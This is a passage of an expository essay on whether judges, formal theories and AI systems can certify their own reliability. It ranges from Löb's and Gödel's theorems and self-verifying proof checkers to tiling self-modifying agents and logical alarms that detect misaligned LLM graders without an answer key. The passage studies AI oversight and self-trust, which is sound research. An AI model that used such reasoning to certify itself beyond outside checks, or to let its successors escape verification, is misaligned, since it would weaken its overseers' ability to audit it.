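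Alston raised the most awkward objection in a 1993 book quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A crystal-ball gazer can use the same defence. *If* the ball is reliable, then what she sees in it is true, and her record of true visions supports the ball. The same holds for any source, however disreputable. A rule that licenses every source equally certifies none of them, because it doesn't separate the good ones from the bad. Alston fell back on a practical argument. We cannot investigate anything without some way of forming beliefs, and we have no reason to exchange our established ways for others that are just as hard to defend. Lammenranta, in *Circularity and Stability*, replies that this is an attempt to evaluate our sources of belief without relying on them, and that it fails. Alston's argument also seems to show at most that it is sensible to go on trusting our senses, which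 a sceptic needn't deny.

Even if Alston is right about the senses, few judges can use his defence. We accept circularity about perception because we have nothing else to check it with. A referee's judgement can be checked against film of the match or by other people watching, so if he appeals to a record he marked himself, the circularity is avoidable. The defence is stronger when there are fewer alternatives, for example when only one examiner can read the language of the scripts. But it fails once there is a real reason to suspect the judge, because that reason also counts against every verdict in the record.

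### Setting aside the reasoning in dispute

A judge usually cites her record because somebody has objected to a verdict, and she has to decide whether she or her critic is wrong. If she reasons that the penalty was just, so a critic who calls it unjust must be mistaken and can be ignored, she could dismiss every critic the same way, including a roomful of people who know more than she does.

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes a principle called Independence to rule this out. When I decide how much weight to give someone's opinion on a question, I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to my own answer. In his example, two friends each work out one share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have equally good records at this, confirmed with a calculator, and neither is tired or drunk. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first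 friend should become much less confident of $43, and he should not go over the same sum again and conclude that his friend slipped. He may use anything that doesn't depend on the disputed sum, such as the calculator record or the number of empty glasses.

Adam Elga, another American philosopher, defends a stronger view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). He argues that if you count an adviser as your equal on some subject, you should give her conclusions the same weight as your own. Otherwise you could conclude that you were the better judge merely by disagreeing with her. If you settled ten disagreements in your own favour, you would have a record of ten successes to her none, but as with Roxanne's gauge, that record would rest on the same judgments it was meant to check.

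Thomas Kelly objected in 2010 that giving both sides of a disagreement equal weight throws away evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One person puts it at 20%, and an equally qualified person puts it at 80%. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that rationality requires both to move equally far when only one made a mistake. In a second case, the two start with badly supported estimates of 70% and 90% and settle on 80%, but averaging their estimates doesn't make the result reasonable.

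Christensen accepts both of Kelly's verdicts and denies that Independence conflicts with them. The principle covers how to respond to one piece of evidence, the fact that somebody disagrees, so following it doesn't guarantee that the resulting opinion is justified. Wrong still has the original evidence, which should have led him to 20% from the start. This seems a good answer, though it makes the principle less useful to a judge who wants reassurance. She can respond perfectly to her critics and still be wrong if she misread the original evidence.

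Christensen uses another example to explain why a judge needs other people for this. He imagines taking part in a drug trial, where he has an even chance of having swallowed a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He has watched film of himself in earlier sessions, heatedly defending absurd answers. He should now be much less sure of his algebra, however clear it seems to him. Someone else working on the same problem can ignore what he swallowed. Noting that he got 43 adds nothing to his confidence in 43, because he can't use his own reaction to the evidence to check that same reaction. Learning that a reliable friend also got 43 would add something.

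Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) gives another reason to resist Independence. Since bias is a systematic departure from what is correct, anyone with opinions about which verdicts are correct is committed to opinions about who is biased. A referee who believes that all his penalties against one club were deserved cannot consistently regard a critic as accurate in judging every one of them unjust. He may have to regard the critic's judgements as biased, even if he knows nothing about the critic's character or loyalties. People who respond to a charge of bias by calling their accuser biased may therefore be reasoning consistently, not merely being defensive.

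It is also hard to say how much a judge should set aside. Suppose someone who denies that a well-documented massacre took place accuses a historian of bias. If she may not use the documents, she can judge her critic by little except his sincerity and education, and he may be sincere and well educated. Yet the documents are surely among her best evidence about which of them is biased. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers further counterexamples to Independence and proposes a revised version that avoids them.

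Kelly seems to be right that a judge with excellent reasons doesn't lose them just because someone complains. But a crooked referee who has convinced himself that his penalties were deserved will also conclude that his critics are biased. A fair referee may be reasonable to conclude this, but the fact that a referee has concluded it doesn't help anyone else tell whether he is fair or crooked.

### Methods that recommend a rival

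Even if a judge's self-praise is uninformative, too much modesty can also make the judge impossible to trust completely. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the American philosopher David Lewis considered rules for making predictions from past observations. We can also use these rules to estimate how accurate various rules will be, including themselves. If a rule gives a rival the higher estimate, nobody can trust it completely, because trusting it would mean switching to the rival. Lewis compared such a rule to a consumer magazine that recommends another consumer magazine over itself.

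In Elga's version, which Littlejohn quotes, *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X, while *Smart Shopper* tells them to buy only toaster Y. *Consumer Reports* also says that it is worthless and that readers should follow *Smart Shopper*. A reader who tries to follow all of *Consumer Reports*' advice has to buy only X and only Y.

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, defends a kind of self-endorsement that can look like vanity. He imagines that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years running. A reader complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters and cars but make an exception for themselves. Elga thinks the complaint has no force, because to recommend a toaster is to put the recommendation forward as a good one, and the editors can't do that while holding that a magazine with contrary recommendations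 is better.

His defence of the editors also shows why their rating is worthless as evidence. If every magazine must rank itself first to be consistent, a terrible magazine will do so too, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. A self-assessment is informative mainly when it is unfavourable, and even then it need not undermine the judge who makes it. A judge who withdraws from a case because her brother is a party limits her claim to reliability, but she can consistently maintain that claim for her other cases.

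The same difficulty arises for anyone who makes modesty a general rule. *Conciliationism* is the view that we should give ground to equally qualified critics. Equally qualified philosophers disagree about this view, so its supporters should apparently give ground on conciliationism itself. Elga's solution is to give ground about many things but not about how to respond to disagreement. He holds that any fundamental rule has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. But philosophers regularly argue for and against conciliationism, so its supporters can be asked to defend it rather than treat it as a starting point.

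Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that conciliationism permanently undermines itself and that we should abandon it. *More hope for conciliationism* defends the view by arguing that it probably follows if evidence of our own fallibility should affect our opinions at all. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen confessed to being "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". His embarrassment is understandable, but a person can doubt a rule and still follow it. The practical lesson for a judge is the smaller one that she relies on any procedure while using it to test her judgement, so she has to examine the procedure itself on some other occasion.

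### Smith's spectator and Nagel's view from nowhere

A judge without a second judge can try to imagine one. Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, centred his account of conscience on this idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He wrote that to judge our own conduct, we try to see it as a fair and impartial spectator would. He described this as dividing himself, "as it were, into two persons", one who examines and one whose conduct is examined.

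Smith compared the method to the way we correct for distance when we judge size by eye. From where he sat writing, a vast landscape of woods and mountains seemed no bigger than the little window he saw it through. He could compare them properly only by moving, at least in imagination, to a place about equally far from both. Our own interests seem too large to us in the same way. Smith thought a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, yet would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China and all its people. But the man would not sacrifice those people to save his finger, because when he has to choose, he can see how small his loss is compared with theirs.

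The imaginary spectator corrects for biases whose direction the judge knows. A referee who knows that he grew up supporting one club can ask whether he would have given the same penalty if the teams had swapped shirts. The question is easy to ask and may well change his mind. But he has to supply the spectator's answer himself, so if he believes without realizing it that visiting teams play dirty, that answer will reflect the same belief.

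Smith saw much of this. He thought we view our own conduct most partially when impartiality matters most, and psychologists have since found that people readily overlook their own biases. His remedy was to rely on general rules, which we form by watching how other people behave and how others react to them when our own interests aren't involved. These rules bring in some outside evidence, but a whole society can share a blind spot. Smith observed that the ancient Greeks let parents abandon newborns to die. He noted that even their philosophers, accustomed to the practice, defended it, so an Athenian who imagined how an impartial spectator would judge it would probably have found nothing wrong.

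Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) describes a more ambitious way of stepping back. On his account, one view is more objective than another if it depends less on the viewer's particular make-up and position. We reach a more objective view by trying to explain our present view and its relation to the world. For example, we notice that things look coloured to us because of how they act on our eyes, and that they act differently on other creatures. We then form a conception of those things that doesn't mention how they look to anyone. We can repeat the process by trying to explain the new view in turn.

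This goes further than imagining a fair-minded onlooker, because it can reveal distortions that all human onlookers share. But Nagel saw that it doesn't reach a view from nowhere. However often we step outside ourselves, he wrote, "something will have to stay behind the lens". The part of us that steps back also shapes the new view, and we can doubt that part too. Nagel didn't conclude that the effort was pointless. Correcting for one distortion improves our view even if we haven't yet discovered others.

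### Several copies of the morning paper

A judge that imagines another judge gets only a version of itself, and repeating its own verdict gives it even less of an independent check. In section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein considers a man who isn't sure he has remembered a train's departure time correctly and checks by picturing the timetable page. Wittgenstein replies that the remembered page can confirm the first memory only if it is itself correct, which somebody could test against the printed timetable. If nothing could test it, the man would be like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true.

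The second copy of the newspaper would carry the story whether or not it was true, so finding it there doesn't make the story more likely to be true (the likelihood ratio is 1). A second copy will settle whether a smudged figure in the first was a 3 or an 8, because the smudge is only on the first. But a reporter's mistake will be in every copy, so a reader who suspects one would do better to call someone who was there.

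## What mathematical logic proves about systems that vouch for themselves

How much support a judge can draw from its own record depends on what counts as good evidence, which philosophers disagree about. In formal logic, the standard is proof, which logicians have defined precisely enough to prove theorems about what a system of proof can and cannot establish about itself.

### Theories and their verdicts

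A *formal theory* consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The statements it proves are its theorems, and we can treat them as its verdicts. A computer can check whether a proof follows the rules. Two examples of formal theories are Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers under addition and multiplication, and ZFC, a theory of sets strong enough for most of mathematics.

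A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel found a way for a theory of numbers to have theorems about itself. He gave every statement and every proof a code number. "S is provable" then becomes the claim that some number has a certain arithmetical property, and "this theory is consistent" becomes the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Since these are claims about numbers, we can ask whether the theory proves them.

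### Löb's theorem

A theory that fully vouched for itself would prove, for every statement S, "if S is provable, then S is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that no consistent theory of moderate strength does this. Such a theory proves "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it also proves S, so a theory that proved it for every S would prove every statement, including contradictions.

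The proof resembles a well-known paradox, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* illustrates with a proof that Santa Claus exists. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose it is true. Then Santa Claus exists if the sentence is true, and we are supposing that it is, so he exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

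Arithmetic cannot define truth for its own statements, so nobody can construct this sentence in Peano arithmetic. But arithmetic can define provability, and Löb's proof uses "provable" where the paradox uses "true". Gödel's code numbers let us construct a sentence L that the theory proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". If the theory also proves "if S is provable, then S", it can derive S as follows.

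1. Suppose L is provable.
2. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S", so that conditional is provable too.
3. The theory can check its own proofs, so if L is provable, then "L is provable" is also provable.
4. Joining the two provable statements from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of S, so S is provable.
5. By our assumption, if S is provable, then S. So S holds.
6. Steps 1 to 5 prove "if L is provable, then S". But that is equivalent to L, so the theory has now proved L.
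7. Having proved L, the theory can check that proof, and so it proves "L is provable".
8. It has also proved "if L is provable, then S", so it proves S.

Unlike the paradox, this argument doesn't prove every statement, because step 5 works only if the theory vouches for itself about S. The argument also needs a theory that can check its own proofs, combine them, and prove that it can do so. Peano arithmetic meets these conditions, though proving this takes about a dozen tedious pages.

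### A proof of one's own consistency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that Löb's theorem yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem when S is the contradiction 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the theory is consistent. A theory of this strength that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

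Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no evidence that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one. Likewise, the judge's full marks for her own ten verdicts were no evidence that she judged well, since the coin-tosser got full marks too. Among the theories covered by Gödel's theorem, only the inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency, so a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent would show that ZFC is inconsistent.

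A consistent theory can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new theory is consistent too, because a contradiction in it would mean that Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency. Yet the new theory proves that it is inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem ended the German mathematician David Hilbert's plan to prove the consistency of powerful theories in a much weaker theory. The weaker theory deals only with finite strings of symbols, and nobody seriously doubts it. ZFC can prove everything the weaker theory proves, so if ZFC can't prove its own consistency, the weaker theory can't either.

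ZFC can still check parts of itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, so if every finite set is consistent, ZFC is too. But each finite set needs its own proof, and ZFC cannot prove the general statement that every such set is consistent.

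### Certificates from above

We could instead accept that ZFC is consistent and add that statement as a new axiom. The resulting theory, ZFC⁺, proves that ZFC is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. Adding an axiom that ZFC⁺ is consistent gives ZFC⁺⁺, and repeating this step gives a sequence of theories, each of which proves that the earlier ones are consistent.

This is a regress of judges in which every step is exact. Proving ZFC consistent in ZFC⁺ won't reassure anyone who doubts ZFC, because ZFC⁺ contains all of ZFC's axioms and one more. If ZFC is inconsistent, so is ZFC⁺, and an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that ZFC is consistent.

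Trusting the later theories in the tower also takes more than trusting that the first is consistent. Take Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory is consistent but proves that it isn't, so adding the true statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction. If the first theory is *sound*, this can't happen, because every axiom we add is true. But the tower gives us no reason to trust that the first theory is sound. Gödel observed in a 1951 lecture that anyone who perceives that a set of axioms is correct also perceives that it is consistent, and so has an insight that doesn't follow from the axioms.

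A theory can certify another without containing it. Soon after Gödel's discovery, the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent. Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that nearly everyone regards the methods in Gentzen's proof as acceptable even by Hilbert's strict standards, except for one principle about a particular infinite ordering. Someone who doubts Peano arithmetic may find that principle easier to accept than all of arithmetic, but they still have to accept something Peano arithmetic can't prove.

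### Turing's tower beyond the finite levels

The tower can go beyond the finite levels. We can combine ZFC, ZFC⁺, ZFC⁺⁺ and so on into one theory, add the statement that this combined theory is consistent, and continue from there. Mathematicians number these further levels with *ordinals*, which extend counting past the whole numbers. The first level after all the finite ones is ω (omega), and the next is ω + 1.

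In his Princeton doctoral thesis, published as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether such a tower could make up for the incompleteness that Gödel had found, so that every problem would be solvable at some level. His first result seemed encouraging. For any true statement that every whole number has some property we can check by calculation, there is a tower starting from Peano arithmetic that proves the statement by level ω + 1.

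Turing himself wrote that this theorem was "of no value". To state that a theory is consistent, we need a rule that describes its axioms, and different rules can describe the same axioms. At the finite levels one rule is obvious, but Welch explains in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* that at level ω we have to choose how to describe the union of all the earlier theories. We can hide the answer to a problem in that choice.

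A simplified version uses Turing's example, Fermat's last theorem, which was still unproved in 1939. Suppose the rule for listing axioms is "the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and also 0 = 1 if Fermat's theorem has a counterexample". We now know that Fermat's theorem is true, so the second part adds nothing and the rule describes ordinary Peano arithmetic. But if we add the statement that the theory this rule describes is consistent, Fermat's theorem follows immediately, because a counterexample would have made 0 = 1 an axiom.

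A mathematician in 1939 who trusted Peano arithmetic could not have used this proof. She would have had reason to accept the new axiom only if she knew that the odd rule described Peano arithmetic, which she could not have known without already knowing that Fermat's theorem was true. Walsh notes that the consistency statements lower in the tower play no part in Turing's proof. The confidence in the theorem that the tower seems to provide was already needed to choose the description.

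In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman added a stronger statement of trust than consistency at each level, roughly that whatever the previous theory proves about each number is true. Every true statement of arithmetic is provable in some tower of this kind. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) proves this result in new ways and shows how many levels are needed. The number depends on how many times the statement alternates between "for every number" and "there is a number". If it begins with "for every" and has three such alternating phrases, ω + 1 levels are enough, and if it has five, ω² + 1 are. Fewer levels are not enough for all statements of these forms. But Feferman's proof, like Turing's, relies on artificial descriptions of theories, which we can recognise as harmless only if we already know that the statement being proved is true.

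Feferman also found single paths through the ordinals along which every arithmetical truth eventually becomes provable. But according to Walsh, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves, so a person who could identify one wouldn't need it to find those truths.

Turing's partial remedy was to allow only a few carefully selected ways of describing the levels. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) calls his theorem "a mixed blessing" and reports that logicians have used his idea to classify the theorems of particular theories. When they stick to descriptions that seem natural, the level at which a statement becomes provable is a useful measure of its strength. But nobody has yet found a convincing definition of "natural", so mathematicians must judge for themselves which descriptions qualify.

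### A proof checker that checks itself

Mathematicians and engineers increasingly rely on *proof checkers*, programs that verify every step of a proof, but a fault in the checker can let a false theorem through. In John Harrison's checker HOL Light, every theorem has to pass through a core of about 400 lines of code, so if the core is right, mistakes elsewhere in the program can't produce a false theorem. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison, then at Intel, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that core.

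Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of HOL Light's consistency within HOL Light itself, so Harrison proved two related results. In one, he added an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets and used the strengthened system to prove that ordinary HOL Light is consistent. He needed the stronger system because a model of HOL Light's whole logic requires larger sets than HOL Light can prove to exist. In the other, he used ordinary HOL Light to prove the consistency of a version without the axiom that an infinite collection exists.

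Neither result certifies exactly the system that produced it, but both cover the faults that worried Harrison most. Nearly all the programming errors found in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables. For example, given "for every x, some number y is greater than x", we may replace x with any number. But if we carelessly replace x with the variable y, we get "some number y is greater than y", which is false. Such an error produces contradictions with or without an axiom of infinity, so a proof about the weakened system can rule it out.

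Harrison acknowledged that a bug in HOL Light might have let through a faulty proof that HOL Light has no bugs. He thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in this one proof. His stronger answer is that HOL Light can write out its proofs in full, so that Isabelle/HOL, a checker with a quite different internal organisation, can check them again. Isabelle/HOL provides an outside check for programming errors, since it is unlikely to contain the same ones. It is a much weaker check for errors in the logic, because the two systems have similar logics.

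Harrison's model left out the parts of the core that let users define new terms and types. He also assumed that the programming language, compiler, operating system and hardware worked correctly, although he knew of a weakness in the language that could let a program tamper with protected data. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, later extended the proof to definitions and to a working implementation of the core in another language, CakeML. Kumar (2016) described a verified compiler for CakeML and a verified core designed to run on it. These proofs greatly reduce how much software a user has to trust, but the user still has to trust the hardware and the logic.

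### Trusting a successor with the same logic

Löb's theorem also matters for a program that can rewrite itself or build a replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent, a program that chooses actions, acts only when it can prove in a theory T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that repeats its design across generations as "tiling itself".

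Before building the successor, the agent has to prove that all the successor's actions will be safe. It knows that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the agent needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It could check the successor's possible actions one by one, but then there would be little point in building a successor that thinks faster or better. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, stresses that an agent usually can't predict exactly what a cleverer successor will do, so it has to judge the successor's reasoning in general terms.

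The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a strong theory can prove that a weaker one is sound about safety. But that successor can then approve only a still weaker one. If the first agent starts on the tenth level of Turing's tower and each successor is one level lower, there are no levels left after a few generations.

One reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggested that the agent need only require its successor to follow the same rule and pass it on. This avoids the obstacle because the agent no longer has to prove that the successor's actions are safe, only that the successor will check them in T. The reader conceded that agents in such a series could never improve their basic logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to an inconsistency when agents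 can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two logics that avoid this.

The obstacle applies to agents that require a proof, and researchers who build self-modifying programs generally don't require one. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, discusses coding agents that edit their own code. Existing systems favour versions that score well on programming tests, on the assumption that those versions will also produce better successors. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's test score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Löb's theorem doesn't constrain these systems, but they depend on the tests measuring the right thing.

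### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

A theory can prove its own consistency if it is too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. The American logician Dan Willard began publishing examples in 1993 and was still extending them in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011). His best-known theories can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product. They can confirm that 6 is 2 times 3, but without the general result they can't carry out the reasoning about their own proofs that Gödel's argument needs. Many of these theories also restrict what counts as a proof.

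Willard's systems cannot prove that any two numbers have a product, which is a serious limitation because the fact is so elementary. Their consistency proofs also involve less self-examination than one might expect. The systems typically contain an axiom stating that the system, including that axiom, is consistent, and the proof simply cites it. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic would produce a contradiction. The hard part was showing that the weaker systems remain consistent with it, which Willard did in ordinary mathematics, outside those systems.

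Fedor Pakhomov's *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) describes a theory that proves the existence of each particular finite set built up from the empty set. Yet any finite selection of its axioms is also true in some finite model. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so the contradiction would have to be true in one of those models, which is impossible. The theory can carry out a version of this argument itself, without an axiom declaring its own consistency. This self-verification is more satisfying, but the theory is again far too weak for ordinary mathematics.

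### Trust in later probabilities

A system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements has another way to avoid Löb's theorem. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that revises its probabilities day by day as it learns which statements have been proved. The probabilities work like market prices at which hypothetical traders, each a reasonably fast program, bet on statements. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices were wrong in a pattern that a fast program could spot, a trader could exploit it indefinitely, so such patterns eventually disappear.

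As a consequence, the algorithm comes to treat its later probabilities as better informed than its current ones, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust. If it assumes that its probability for a statement will be above 90% on some later day, then under that assumption its probability today should be at least about 90%. They proved that the algorithm comes ever closer to meeting this condition, even when it can't yet work out what its later probabilities will be.

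Gödel's theorem still holds. If the algorithm learns from the theorems of Peano arithmetic, its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent never settles at 100%, though it becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up in proofs below any given length. The guarantee also covers only the long run, so it doesn't establish whether today's probabilities are any good. The growing list of proved theorems, not the algorithm itself, determines what the traders win.

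Other researchers have looked for weaker forms of self-trust. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates quantities from informal arguments and revises its estimates when it sees new arguments. Such a program could trust itself in the sense of raising its estimate when it learns that a good argument for a large value exists, even without seeing the argument. The paper finds this plausible, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, but nobody had yet built the estimator. In *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned notes that build on a 2025 paper, an agent has to predict which action its later self will think best. An error in that prediction carries over to the final result without growing, but unless learning reduces the error towards zero, the agent may still fail to endorse its later self.

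### Consistent but biased

Gödel's theorem and Löb's are about the consistency and soundness of formal theories, so they don't establish that no system can verify its own objectivity. A referee who gives every close call to the home side is consistent, because he never contradicts himself, but he is badly biased. Soundness is closer to what we want from a judge, but it is too strict because it allows no errors. An impartial referee who makes a few random mistakes isn't sound either.

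The theorems also depend on conditions that courts and language models don't meet. A theory has fixed axioms and proves everything that follows from them, so a single contradiction makes it prove every statement. A court that decides two similar cases in opposite ways isn't committed to every possible verdict.

Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about itself but doesn't stop it from gathering evidence. A referee can count how many of his disputed penalties went to the home side and compare them with film of the matches. An AI system can take a test with an answer key and report its score. Even if a referee could prove that his rulings will never contradict one another, as Willard's theories prove of themselves, he would still need the film to check whether they were correct.

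## What comparing judges reveals when there is no answer key

A referee can check his penalties against film if somebody recorded the match, but many verdicts have no such record. Nobody can look up whether a convicted man committed the crime, or which of two essays is better. But we can often have another judge decide the same cases, then compare the two sets of verdicts.

### What disagreement proves

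Suppose two judges each answer yes or no in the same 100 cases and differ on 30 of them. One judge is wrong in each of those 30 cases, so they have made at least 30 errors between them. At least one judge must have made 15 or more of those errors, so we know, without knowing the right answer to any case, that they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. We can't tell from the comparison which judge is better, and one could still be perfect while the other is only 70% accurate.

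Agreement would not prove anything comparable, because if the judges had agreed on all 100 cases, they might both have been right every time or wrong every time.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, applied this kind of reasoning to 290 American criminal trials. Researchers had asked the judge in each trial how they would have decided the case, and the answer matched the jury's verdict 77% of the time. Given how often judges and juries each favoured conviction, they would have agreed 62% of the time by chance. In the 23% of cases where they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong, so their average accuracy was at most 88.5%. Spencer assumed that judges were on average at least as accurate as juries, and that the two tended, if anything, to go wrong in the same cases. On those assumptions, juries were right in at most about 87% of the trials. He could not set a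 lower limit, because a trial in which the same false testimony fooled both judge and jury counts as agreement.

### Alarms that need no answer key

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns the argument from disagreement into a general test. The user sets a minimum standard, for example that each judge must be right on at least half of the true yeses and at least half of the true noes. A program then checks, for every possible number of true yeses, whether all the judges could meet the standard given their verdicts. If there is no number for which they could, at least one judge falls short.

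*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Language models graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 wrong and 47 right. Suppose both met the standard. If Mistral Large caught at least half of the wrong answers, at most 54 were wrong. If GPT-4 Turbo passed at least half of the right answers, at most 94 were right. That makes at most 148 answers, but there were 281, so at least one of the graders failed. The answer key, which the alarm doesn't use, shows that both did. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo passed 21 of the 44 right ones.

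The alarm cannot identify the faulty judge, and it does not go off when all the judges make the same mistakes. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't locate the fire or put it out. The alarm also presupposes that the questions have right answers. When it goes off, it proves only that no possible answer key would let all the judges meet the standard, so the fault may lie in the questions.

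The same reasoning applies to the human experts whose votes often serve as an answer key. Experts who compared chatbot answers for MT-Bench, a widely used test of AI judges, agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Two experts who disagree on a fifth of the cases cannot both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should always report the limit that the disagreements place on the experts' accuracy.

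### Scoring three judges against one another

If we assume that three judges make errors independently, we can calculate each judge's accuracy rather than only put limits on it. This strong assumption means that one judge's mistake on a case does not make the others more likely to be wrong about it.

For each judge, let *x* be twice the accuracy minus 1. A perfect judge has *x* = 1, a coin-tosser has *x* = 0, and a judge who is always wrong has *x* = −1. Two judges agree on a yes-or-no case when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are 0.9 and 0.8, they agree with probability

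0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Twice this agreement rate minus 1 is 0.48, which is the product of the two judges' *x* values, 0.8 and 0.6. The same rule holds for any pair:

2 × agreement − 1 = *x*₁*x*₂.

Add a third judge with an accuracy of 0.7, and so an *x* of 0.4. This judge agrees with the first at a rate of 0.66 and with the second at a rate of 0.62. Now forget the accuracies and keep only the three agreement rates, which anyone can observe. They give the products *x*₁*x*₂ = 0.48, *x*₁*x*₃ = 0.32 and *x*₂*x*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve the first judge and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves

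*x*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So *x*₁ is 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy is 0.9, as it should be. The other two follow in the same way.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. To choose between the two solutions, we have to assume that the judges do better than chance or use a little outside information. If all three judges are right on a single case with a known answer, that result favours the higher accuracies by 84 to 1.

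The simple formula also assumes that each judge is equally accurate on true yeses and true noes. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and all three judges are right on 95% of the yeses but only 60% of the noes. Their real accuracy is 77.5%, but the formula gives about 83%. The noes are hard for all three judges, so their errors tend to fall on the same cases. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that an earlier published solution did not account for this.

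Statisticians avoid the problem by giving each judge two error rates, one for cases where the true answer is yes and one for cases where it is no. Three judges then have six error rates, and the proportion of true yeses is a seventh unknown. Their verdicts on a case can form eight patterns, from three yeses to three noes. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, therefore give three as the minimum number of judges unless we add assumptions.

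*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) provided a practical way to do the calculation, even with more judges and more than two possible verdicts. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdict on each case, and estimates each judge's error rates by comparing their verdicts with that guess. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to more accurate judges, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. One of the first applications was to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

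Even two judges are enough to estimate error rates if they examine two groups, one in which the condition is more common than in the other, and their error rates are the same in both groups. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) used results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, given in a school district in the southern United States and at a Missouri sanatorium. Without treating either test as correct, they estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of people with the disease. Earlier researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, and the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. The match is reassuring because the estimates would probably have been too low if the two tests had often missed the same patients.

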